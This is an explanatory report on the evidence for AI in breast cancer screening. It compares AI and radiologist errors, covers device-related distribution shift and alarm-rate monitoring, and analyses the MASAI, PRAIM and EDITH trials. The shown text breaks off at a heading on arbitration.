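*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) found no decline in cancer detection during long reading sessions in the English screening programme, contrary to the popular argument for AI that people's attention fades and a machine's doesn't. The idea that attention fades goes back to the Second World War, when radar operators detected fewer aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. The 2024 study covered the decisions of 360 readers on mammograms from more than a million women. Sensitivity did not change over 200 mammograms read without a break of at least 20 minutes. The recall rate fell from 4.7%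 to 3.2%, mostly because readers raised fewer false alarms, and the average time per woman fell from 74 to 55 seconds. In half of the data, the two readers read the same batch in opposite orders, and both showed the same pattern, so it was not caused by easier cases coming later.

A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss found that cancer detection declined slightly over the first 100 cases. Readers found 0.2 fewer cancers per 1,000 women, but they also raised 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000. Fatigue is therefore a weaker argument for AI in breast screening than it sounds. These readers chose their own pace and breaks, so the result may not apply to an inspector who has to keep up with a conveyor belt.

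Radiologists also disagree with each other. Van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, asked 14 radiologists to describe 26 difficult cancers. The radiologists' agreement on how visible the cancers were, their shape and how likely they were to be malignant was below 0.40, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Double reading depends on such differences, because a second reader who always agreed with the first would find nothing new.

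### How AI systems go wrong

Researchers have described AI errors in less detail than human ones. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* reviewed seven studies with 447,676 screening examinations. Most of the studies counted only misses and false alarms, and only one reported how often the AI marked the wrong place.

The clearest pattern is in the false alarms. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 Norwegian mammograms that two AI systems both ranked among the most suspicious 5%, although both radiologists had judged them normal and no cancer appeared in the next six years. In about 70% of these cases, the AI had marked calcifications, small specks of calcium that are common in healthy breasts. None of the 120 cases had an AI mark on a lump with spiky edges, the most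 common sign among the cancers in the study. The study shows that two AI systems can make the same mistake, but not how often they do, because it selected cases that both got wrong.

Radiologists and AI systems tend to raise different false alarms. In a University of California, Los Angeles, study of three-dimensional mammograms, the AI and the radiologists each raised false alarms on 10% of examinations, but only 13% of these overlapped, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025). False alarms raised only by the AI were usually for harmless calcifications, whereas those raised only by the radiologists were usually for masses, according to AuntMinnie's *False-positive DBT findings differ between AI, radiologists*. A human who reviews the AI's alarms should therefore find many of them easy to dismiss.

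An earlier mammogram makes a false alarm even easier to recognize, because a speck that has not changed in years is probably harmless. In the Norwegian review, radiologists judged 93% of the AI's false alarms to be normal when they had earlier mammograms to compare, and 58% in a similar group of women without earlier mammograms available. The radiologists knew that none of the women had cancer, which must have raised both figures. Many AI systems can't compare a mammogram with earlier ones, and they don't take into account a woman's symptoms or medical history unless someone builds that information in.

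An AI may also pick up signs that people don't recognise. *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms* studied cancers that two AI systems had given high scores at both previous screens. Four years before diagnosis, the systems had already marked the right place in about 60% of them. Radiologists who looked back at those images found no sign of cancer, or only a faint and unspecific one, in 89%. The study included only cancers with high early scores, so the 60% doesn't apply to cancers in general.

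### A third reader in Germany

In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI errors on the same women. They followed 15,356 women screened at six German sites between August 2023 and February 2024. Two of ten radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Transpara, a commercial AI system, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. If either radiologist found a mammogram suspicious, or the AI scored it 10, it went to a consensus conference, where the radiologists could see the AI's result.

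Doctors eventually diagnosed 115 breast cancers. The table shows how many of these cancers each arrangement flagged and how many women it would have sent to the conference. Lehnen and colleagues calculated the figures for one reader by averaging the ten radiologists' results.

| Who reads | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Women sent to the conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader (average) | 88 | 76.5% | 887 |
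| AI alone | 102 | 88.7% | 1,223 |
| Two readers | 105 | 91.3% | 1,403 |
| One reader and AI | 111 | 96.5% | 1,848 |
| Two readers and AI | 115 | 100% | 2,264 |

The AI found ten cancers that both radiologists missed, but it missed 13 that at least one of them found. Adding it to two readers raised the number of cancers found by 9.5%. It also sent 861 more women to the conference and led to 149 more recalls, about 15 for every additional cancer.

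Nine of the ten cancers found by the AI alone were invasive and of a type that usually grows slowly, and the tenth was still confined to a milk duct. About half of the nine were lobular cancers, which start in the milk-producing glands and often distort the surrounding tissue without forming a clear lump. Radiologists find such distortions difficult, and *Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that they account for between 12% and 45% of missed breast cancers. In the German study, the AI flagged 33 of the 36 invasive cancers that showed distortion, and the average reader flagged 24.

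Four of the 13 cancers the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast cancer drugs act on. At least one radiologist had found each of these four. Three of them appeared as plain dense areas, with no calcifications or distortion.

| Type of cancer | Flagged by AI | Flagged by the average reader |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing invasive type | 53 of 59 | 40 of 59 |
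| Lobular | 13 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| All other invasive types | 35 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Triple-negative | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

(Some cancers appear in more than one row.)

The evidence that AI is better at finding slow-growing cancers is stronger than the evidence that people are better at finding aggressive ones. People's apparent advantage is a difference of two cancers out of 12, which could easily be chance. Lehnen and colleagues point out that in MASAI, the large Swedish trial, the number of aggressive cancers found also rose. But the value of AI's advantage is less certain, because some slow-growing tumours would never have harmed the woman.

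Other studies also suggest that AI does not always miss one kind of cancer and people another. The AI in Germany did particularly well on small tumours, flagging 36 of the 39 invasive cancers of up to 10 millimetres, while the average reader flagged 28. Van Winkel and colleagues found the reverse with a different AI system. The cancers it missed had a median size of 9 millimetres, and those that human readers missed had a median of 21. Their comparison covered only 26 cancers, 15 missed by the AI and 11 by people, but the kinds of cancer an AI misses may well differ between products.

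### How much do the misses overlap?

If the German readers and the AI had missed cancers independently, one reader and the AI together would have found

1 − (0.235 × 0.113) = 97.3%

of the cancers. The study's estimate is 96.5%, so their misses were close to independent. Two radiologists should have found 94.5% by the same formula but found only 91.3%. In other words, radiologists tended to miss the same cancers as each other more than they missed the same cancers as the AI.

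A radiologist and the AI also shared fewer false alarms than two radiologists did. The counts imply that the average radiologist flagged roughly 800 women without cancer and the AI roughly 1,120, with only about 180 women flagged by both. Two radiologists, each with about 800 false alarms, shared about 300. An AI is therefore more useful than a second radiologist if the aim is to add a reader that makes different mistakes, but it leaves more false alarms for the conference to sort out.

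However, the errors look nearly independent partly because the study did not follow women long enough to count interval cancers. The 115 cancers therefore exclude any that both radiologists and the AI missed, which are the cases where human and machine errors overlap. Lehnen and colleagues cite earlier research that found the German programme detected about 70% of cancers. If that rate held here, the 105 cancers found by two readers would imply a total of about 150, including 35 that both readers and the AI missed. One reader and the AI would then have found 74% of the cancers, compared with the 87% expected if their errors were independent.

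A much larger British study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's AI on mammograms from 115,973 women at five NHS screening services. Like Warren and colleagues, the team, which included Google researchers, counted cancers found within 39 months, including those found at the next screen. By this count, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and a slightly lower specificity, 94.3% compared with 95.2%. The AI's sensitivity would have been 91.3% if only cancers found at the original screen had counted.

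The AI flagged 25% of the interval cancers, but some of those flags were lucky, because it marked the exact site of the tumour in only 58% of the flagged cases. It both flagged and correctly located about one interval cancer in seven.

Kelly and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the AI replaced the second reader. Before arbitration, one reader and the AI would have flagged 231 cancers that two humans missed, and missed 40 that two humans flagged. Together, they would have flagged about 10.2 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 9.3 for the AI alone and 7.5 for the first reader alone. If their misses had been independent, they would have flagged about 12.8. The difference corresponds to a correlation of around 0.6 between their misses.

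Much of this overlap is unavoidable, because no combination of readers could have found tumours that were not yet visible at the original screen. The German and British results are therefore compatible. A human and an AI often make up for each other's misses when a cancer is visible, but at screening neither can detect many of the cancers that appear later.

The British data also show how much human readers gain from seeing a woman's earlier mammograms. Among women attending for the first time, who had no earlier mammograms, the AI would have recalled 7.1% and the first reader recalled 11.8%, and the AI flagged slightly more cancers. Among women who had been screened before, the AI also flagged more cancers, but it would have recalled more women than the human readers did.

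### When the images change

Between November 2023 and February 2024, Kelly and colleagues ran the same AI at 12 London screening sites. It analysed mammograms from 9,266 women soon after they were taken, but did not affect the women's care. The researchers had set its thresholds using older data, mostly from 2016. After about two weeks, the AI was flagging 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers were recalling 3.8% and 5.3%, respectively.

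This is an example of distribution shift, in which new images differ from those used to build or adjust the AI. New equipment was probably one cause. In the older data, the AI had flagged 10.9% of women whose mammograms came from a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those from an older Hologic model. Human readers' specificity had also risen since 2016, which widened the gap between them and the AI.

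A small change in the images can have a large effect on the alarm rate. Suppose a programme sets the threshold so that 5% of healthy women score above it. It then buys a machine that processes images differently, which raises every woman's score by 0.4 standard deviations. Many healthy women who used to score just below the threshold now score just above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of healthy women who trigger an alarm rises from 5% to 10.7%.

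In this example, every score has risen by the same amount, so the women are still ranked in the same order and the AUC is unchanged. The AI can tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, and raising the threshold by that amount solves the problem. In London, too, the AUC was the same as in the older data, at 0.98 when each breast was counted separately.

A downward shift in scores is more dangerous than an upward one. If every score fell by 0.4 standard deviations, an AI that used to find 80% of cancers would find 67%. The change could be mistaken for an improvement because the AI would flag only 2% of healthy women.

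Kelly and colleagues responded by raising the threshold. They wanted the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader did, and to cause less than 2.5 times as many arbitrations as two human readers. At one service, the share of women the AI flagged fell to 6.7%, against 4.7% for the first reader, which met the first target. At the other, it fell only to 10%, against 4.7%, so one adjustment did not meet that target there.

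Sometimes changing the threshold can't fix the problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, tested another commercial AI on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three kinds of machine. With the same threshold for all three, it flagged 23.5% of mammograms from the Siemens machine but 5.0% of those from the Philips machine. It missed 2 of the 62 screen-detected cancers on the Siemens machine and 12 of the 33 on the Philips machine. The developer had trained it mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

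Blum and colleagues then chose the best threshold for each machine. The share of mammograms flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7% overall, and the AI found two more of the screen-detected cancers. But it still missed 8 of the 33 on the Philips machine. The AI was worse at separating cancers from healthy tissue on the Philips images, rather than just scoring them all too high or too low. Blum and colleagues suggest that programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines.

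If an AI misreads images from a new type of mammography machine, it makes the same error on every image from that type of machine, at every site that uses the AI. A radiologist who misjudges those images affects only the women whose mammograms that radiologist reads, and a colleague may notice the error.

Interval cancers take years to appear, so to detect a shift sooner, Kelly and colleagues monitored the AI's alarm rate, which is available immediately. If the usual rate is 6%, the AI should flag about 60 of the next 1,000 women. Chance alone would rarely take that number below 45 or above 75, so a jump to 110 would be obvious. Comparing the AI's rate with the human readers' rate for the same women helps to find the cause. If more women than usual had suspicious mammograms, both rates should rise, but if only the AI's rate rises, the cause is probably the AI or the images it receives.

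Sensitivity is much harder to monitor because cancers are rare. Among 1,000 women there might be nine cancers that screening can find. If the AI's sensitivity fell from 90% to 75%, it would flag about seven of them instead of eight, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The whole London trial included only 73 cancers.

An AI system's errors can also change while its alarm rate stays steady. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an old and a new version of Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The share given the top score barely moved, from 10.1% to 10.7%. The new version gave that score to 93.5% of the screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 gained the top score and 24 lost it, so the total hardly changed. A radiologist who had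 learned where the old version tended to fail would have to learn this again for the new one. Larsen and colleagues could see the change only because they ran both versions on stored mammograms from women whose outcomes they already knew.

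## Does AI support find more cancers in breast screening?

Software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms is much older than today's AI. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system for computer-aided detection (CAD) in 1998, and in 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying more for mammograms read with it. A radiologist would read the mammogram, then switch on the marks and recheck those spots. American hospitals adopted CAD quickly, based mostly on tests on stored mammograms.

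Two large studies of everyday practice then found no gain in accuracy. In one of them, *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, Fenton and colleagues (2007) followed 43 American facilities from 1998 to 2002, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000.

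In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman and colleagues (2015) examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009. Radiologists had used CAD for about four in five of them. The cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 women both with and without CAD, and specificity was almost the same. Among radiologists who used CAD for some mammograms and not for others, sensitivity was lower with it. Both studies compared one radiologist using the software with one radiologist working alone. Because CAD did not improve one radiologist's results, one radiologist with CAD was unlikely to outperform two readers.

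Programmers largely specified what CAD should look for, and it marked so many harmless spots that radiologists got used to dismissing its marks. Today's systems learn from examples instead. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that the developers of Transpara, the commercial AI in the German third-reader study, built and tested it on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. These included older mammograms with visible cancers that radiologists had missed. Transpara also scores each examination as a whole, so a screening programme can use the score to decide how many people read it. But CAD had looked good on stored mammograms too, so the new systems needed testing in real screening.

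### A randomised trial in Sweden

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden from April 2021 to December 2022. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, only 172 declined to take part. After each mammogram, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned the woman to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. The radiologists knew which group she was in, but she and the person taking the images did not. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

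In the AI group, Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For the roughly 30% of mammograms that scored 8 or above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to search the images themselves before switching the marks on. The archive flagged the top 1% of mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists were supposed to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false.

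In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. The second could see the first radiologist's decision, as is usual in that part of Sweden, so the readings were less independent than in Germany. In both groups, radiologists could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two of them decided together.

The table combines the results from Hernström and colleagues with the two-year follow-up in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

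| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without breast cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
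| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and false alarms were almost unchanged. The 44% drop in reading workload follows almost directly from the design. If nine-tenths of mammograms get one reader and one-tenth get two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, and meetings about difficult cases add a little. The AI failed to process 342 mammograms in its group. Two radiologists read these in the usual way, as they would have to in a hospital that adopted the system, and the trial still counted them as AI-supported.

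Part of the reason that less reading found more cancers must be that the software pointed out tumours that radiologists had overlooked. Sorting the mammograms by score may also have helped. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in MASAI, about one in 18 women with a score of 10 had cancer, compared with about one in 160 in the AI group as a whole. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so radiologists may have searched the high-score mammograms better. The instruction to recall most of the top 1% could also have contributed. MASAI tested all of this as a package, so nobody can tell from the results how much each part contributed.

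The trial compared AI-supported reading with reading by two humans, the relevant standard for European screening programmes. It didn't measure the AI's performance alone, so it can't show complementarity.

The results may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) notes that MASAI was done in one country and used one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The Swiss study of another AI showed that the machine can matter a great deal. All the reading in MASAI took place at a single centre, where 16 radiologists recalled about 2% of women. Programmes that normally recall more women might see a different effect on false alarms.

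### The "12% reduction" in interval cancers

MASAI's main outcome was the interval cancer rate. Fewer interval cancers would mean that screening had found more tumours in time, while extra cancers found at screening are only an indirect sign of benefit. Over two years, 82 women in the AI group and 93 in the standard group had an interval cancer, a ratio of 0.88 after adjusting for group size.

Many reports presented this ratio as a finding that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%. Lund University, which ran the trial, announced "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, put a "12% reduction" in the headline of *MASAI RCT* (2026). The radiologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain called the reduction a clinically relevant improvement.

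The trial did not establish a reduction in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. With so few cancers, a gap of 11 or more would appear in about four out of ten such trials even if AI made no difference.

The trial established non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. The researchers had decided to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20, given the saving in work. The upper end of the confidence interval was just below 1.20, so AI-supported reading met this criterion. The trial did not show a reduction in interval cancers, which would have required the whole interval to lie below 1.

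A ratio of 0.88 is still the best single estimate from the data, and a small reduction is quite plausible. Confirming it would take a far larger trial, with roughly 1.2 million women needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction at MASAI's interval cancer rates.

The same caution applies to the types of interval cancer. The AI group had fewer that were invasive (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than two centimetres or had grown into nearby tissue (38 against 48), and fewer of the subtypes that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59). Lund University describes the last result as "27 percent fewer aggressive subtypes". All three differences favour the AI group, but the categories overlap, so one large, aggressive tumour counts in all three. Gommers and colleagues report the differences only descriptively. Even the largest of them, 43 against 59, would arise by chance in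 about one trial in nine.

The difference in sensitivity is better supported, with a probability of about 3% that chance alone would produce one this large. Sensitivity here counts every interval cancer as a miss:

AI group: 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
standard group: 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the improvement in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the comparison group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Sensitivity calculated this way therefore rises with every additional cancer found at screening, including any that would never have harmed the woman.

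### An alert for German radiologists

In MASAI, AI replaced most of the second readings. The German study PRAIM kept two human readers for every mammogram and looked at what AI adds. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues) reports its results for 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists could read any mammogram in either their usual software or an AI viewer made by the company Vara. A woman counted as part of the AI group if at least one of her two readers used the Vara viewer. For more than half of that group, only one reader did.

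The AI labelled about 57% of mammograms "normal" in the radiologist's list and selected the most suspicious 1.5% for its safety net. The radiologist first read each selected mammogram without any sign that the AI had selected it, and saw an alert only after calling it unsuspicious. The alert showed the suspicious region, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. This order makes the radiologist search first and avoids the stream of marks that made CAD tiresome.

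Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the numbers were as follows:

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| The AI selected the mammogram for the safety net | 3,959 |
| A radiologist called it unsuspicious and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| A radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
| The programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors found cancer | 204 |

More than a third of the women recalled after an accepted alert had cancer, compared with about one in seven of all the women recalled in the AI group. The 204 cancers make up 12% of those found in the group, and 142 of them were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues probably overstate the effect when they write that these cancers "would have been missed otherwise". According to the data description published with *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI*, an alert counts as accepted if any one reader changed their mind. The other reader may already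 have flagged some of these women, which would have been enough to send them to the consensus conference.

The headline result is 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, a difference of 17.6% with a confidence interval from 5.7% to 30.8%. These figures come from a statistical model. The raw counts look quite different:

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
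|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In PRAIM's raw data, AI support is associated with slightly more detected cancers and clearly more recalls. After adjustment, it is associated with many more detected cancers and about the same number of recalls. The reliability of PRAIM's findings therefore depends on the reliability of the adjustment.

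Eisemann and colleagues had good reason to adjust their comparison, because the women were not randomised and the radiologists chose which viewer to use for each mammogram. Some radiologists preferred to read mammograms the AI had labelled "normal" in the Vara viewer and the rest in their usual software, partly because the Vara viewer at first could not enlarge all four images at once. As a result, the AI had labelled 59.4% of mammograms "normal" in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group.

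The AI group had a larger share of mammograms labelled "normal", which makes AI support look less effective than it is. Screening found about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women whose mammograms had that label and about 14 per 1,000 among the others. If AI had no effect on what radiologists found, this difference would have led to about 5.9 cancers found per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.7 in the control group. Screening still found more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group than in the control group.

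The researchers could make this adjustment because the software had scored every mammogram, including those in the control group. For each mammogram, they estimated how likely it was to end up in the AI group, given who the readers were and whether the AI had labelled it "normal". They gave the most weight to mammograms that could easily have ended up in either group. In effect, they compared the same readers on similar mammograms with and without AI. The AI group's higher raw recall rate disappears in this comparison, which suggests that the readers who used AI most were ones who recalled more women anyway.

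The method can correct only for what the researchers recorded. If a radiologist glanced at the images or the woman's notes before picking a viewer, the two groups could still differ in ways that the label doesn't capture. Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a sham version of AI support that should have had no effect. It gave a difference of 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the margin of error ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, which could hide a bias of several percentage points. Three of the authors work for Vara. PRAIM is good evidence that the alert finds cancers, since doctors can trace 204 cancers to women for whom a radiologist accepted the alert, but the size of the overall gain is less certain than in a randomised trial.

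PRAIM also did not test whether AI reduced radiologists' workload. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms labelled "normal", 30 seconds on unlabelled ones and 99 seconds on those in the safety net. But the researchers could not time the control group, and mammograms that the AI labels normal would probably be quick to read without AI.

### Evidence from other programmes

In ScreenTrustCAD, at Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and a commercial AI, Lunit's Insight, all read the mammograms of 55,581 women. The researchers could then work out what the AI alone and each combination of readers would have found. According to AuntMinnie, the three together flagged all 269 women whose cancers were detected at screening. One radiologist and the AI flagged 261, two radiologists flagged 250 and the AI alone flagged 246.

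One radiologist with AI therefore found 15 more cancers than the AI alone. They must also have found more than either radiologist alone, since two radiologists together found only 250. The pair meets the definition of complementarity on cancers found, but it would have led to nearly twice as many recalls as the AI alone. Compared with two radiologists, the AI alone would have cut recalls by nearly half, while one radiologist with AI would have cut them by 4%, a figure from Eisemann and colleagues' summary of the study. Even the result for the AI alone includes some human judgment, because doctors discussed the flagged mammograms before recalling anyone.

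The study's design avoids comparing different women. However, every mammogram had two human readers, and a radiologist who knows that a colleague will also look may read differently from one who is the only human reader. The 269 cancers also exclude any that all three readers missed.

In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer*, Lauritzen and colleagues (2024) compared screening results in Denmark's Copenhagen region before and after AI came into routine use. Before the change, two radiologists read the mammograms without AI. Afterwards, one radiologist read those that the AI rated as likely to be normal, and two read the rest with AI support. The cancer detection rate rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, the recall rate fell from 3.1% to 2.5%, and radiologists did about a third less reading. Other things may also have changed between the two periods,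 including the readers and the women's screening history.

South Korea usually has one reader per mammogram, so AI support there only has to improve on a single reader. Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)*, followed 24,543 women. Breast radiologists found 123 cancers without AI and 140 with it, an increase of 14%, and recalled about the same number of women either way. CAD failed in this same comparison in the United States. American researchers announced a large randomised trial, PRISM, in 2025.

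In all of these studies, AI support found more cancers than the usual reading by one or two people, without a large rise in recalls. But randomised trials, the strongest design, are rare. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported any results when its final results came out in January 2026.

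Health services have started using AI without waiting for a second trial. Many Swedish regions already use it in screening, says Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, in Lund University's announcement. She describes the bar to getting started as "rather low", since it mostly involves connecting the software to existing systems. The European guideline group still advises against using one reader with AI, the method used for nine in ten women in MASAI's AI group.

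### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

Finding more cancers is not always good for women. Some tumours grow so slowly that they would never have caused symptoms, and doctors call finding them overdiagnosis. A woman with such a tumour goes through surgery, and perhaps radiotherapy or years of drugs, without benefit. Doctors can't identify overdiagnosis in an individual patient, because they treat nearly every cancer they find and so don't learn how it would have developed untreated. A more sensitive reader will find more tumours that need treatment and more that don't, and the cancer detection rate doesn't distinguish between them.

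The usual reply is to look at tumour types. The main worry is in situ cancers, which are still confined to the milk ducts, and especially low-grade ones, whose cells look nearly normal and which often never spread. In MASAI, 53 of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group were invasive. Most of these extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, the stage at which screening is meant to catch them. The AI group also had 21 more invasive cancers of subtypes that tend to be more aggressive. Of the 23 extra in situ cancers, about half were high-grade, and low-grade ones did not increase. Hernström and colleagues conclude that AI support helps find clinically relevant cancers early.

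The PRAIM results are less reassuring. After adjustment, detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, an increase of 68%. Detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase of 8% that could be due to chance. In situ cancers therefore account for more than half of the overall increase in detection. Among invasive cancers, the least aggressive grade became more common and the most aggressive grade less common. There is no obvious reason why an alert would make radiologists find fewer aggressive tumours, so that decrease may be due to chance or the adjustment.

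Results from smaller studies also differ on whether the additional cancers found with AI are aggressive. In the German third-reader study, nine of the ten cancers that only the AI found were of a slow-growing type. Eisemann and colleagues report that most of the additional cancers were aggressive in an earlier study of AI as a third reader, by Ng and colleagues.

MASAI's cancer counts offer a more direct clue about overdiagnosis than tumour types do. Women were randomly assigned to the groups, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. But over two years, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the standard group, including interval cancers in both. Chance could explain part of the difference of 65, but probably not all of it.

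Most of the 76 extra cancers found at screening in the AI group would have caused no symptoms for at least two years. If all of them had been about to cause symptoms, the group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and the confidence interval allows for at most about 33 fewer.

These cancers may still be harmful. Many breast cancers take years to produce a lump, and removing a cancer at 5 millimetres is better than removing it at 20. If AI mostly brings diagnoses forward, the standard group's total should catch up at later screens. Any gap that never closes is overdiagnosis. MASAI's planned outcomes don't include cancers found at the next screening round, and the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. PRAIM's researchers expect follow-up of two to three years to show whether the additional in situ cancers lead to fewer invasive cancers later.

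### The British trial

A much larger trial has just begun. The National Health Service started recruiting in late 2026 for EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health), to which it will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), plans for 660,000 participants at about 30 screening centres and describes three groups of equal size:

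- In the control group, two people read each mammogram.
- In the second group, AI takes the place of the second reader. One person reads the mammogram, and the AI then looks for cancers that person might have missed.
- In the third group, AI comes first. One person reads the mammograms with low scores and two read those with high scores, all knowing the AI's result. Mammograms with very high scores always go to arbitration.

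In every group, people arbitrate disagreements, and at least one person looks at every mammogram. Each centre runs all three arrangements and switches between them at random from one clinic day to the next. Women can opt out. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* warns them that AI may flag more harmless areas than people do, which could lead to more recalls.

EDITH has two main outcomes, the cancer detection rate and the recall rate. The researchers will treat one additional cancer detected per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain, a figure they took from MASAI. They will accept at most two additional recalls per 1,000. With about 220,000 women in each group, the trial should reliably detect a gain of one cancer per 1,000. It can also show whether MASAI's result holds in a programme that screens every three years.

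EDITH will also compare AI products. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported plans to test five AI systems. Each centre uses one, chosen at random. Towards the end, the researchers will run the participating systems on stored mammograms from the trial to see which works best with each make of machine. This should also show how accurate each AI is alone. Every group in the trial itself has a human reader, so the trial can't directly test whether adding a human reader improves on AI alone.

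The trial's size matters most for interval cancers. At England's usual rate, each group should have around 660, compared with fewer than 100 in each group of MASAI. If the ratio in EDITH were 0.88, as in MASAI, the confidence interval would run from about 0.79 to 0.98. EDITH could then confirm the 12% reduction that MASAI could not, although randomising by clinic day would widen the interval slightly. The researchers will also count cancers found at the next screen, three years later, which is the evidence missing from the argument about overdiagnosis.

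Recruitment is due to run until November 2028, so these answers will not be complete until late 2031, when the last women finish three years of follow-up. The main analysis will come earlier, before all the interval cancers have been counted. If it shows more cancers and few extra recalls, the NHS will face pressure to introduce AI for everyone immediately. Women from the control group would then have AI-supported readings at their next screen, which could find the same kind of slow-growing tumours that AI had already found in the other groups. The total number of cancers found in each group would become more similar whether or not those tumours were dangerous, so researchers could no longer use the trial to distinguish earlier diagnosis from overdiagnosis.

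The AI systems will have changed by then, and new versions can miss different cancers than old ones do. In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the EDITH trial but warns that it will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists.

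## What happens when a human can overrule the AI's alarm?

Arbitrators in EDITH can remove the AI's false alarms, but they can also dismiss a cancer that only the AI flagged. In the clinical studies where clinicians with AI did worse than the AI alone, rejecting the AI's correct advice (under-reliance) was more common than following its wrong advice.

### Arbitration at two London centres

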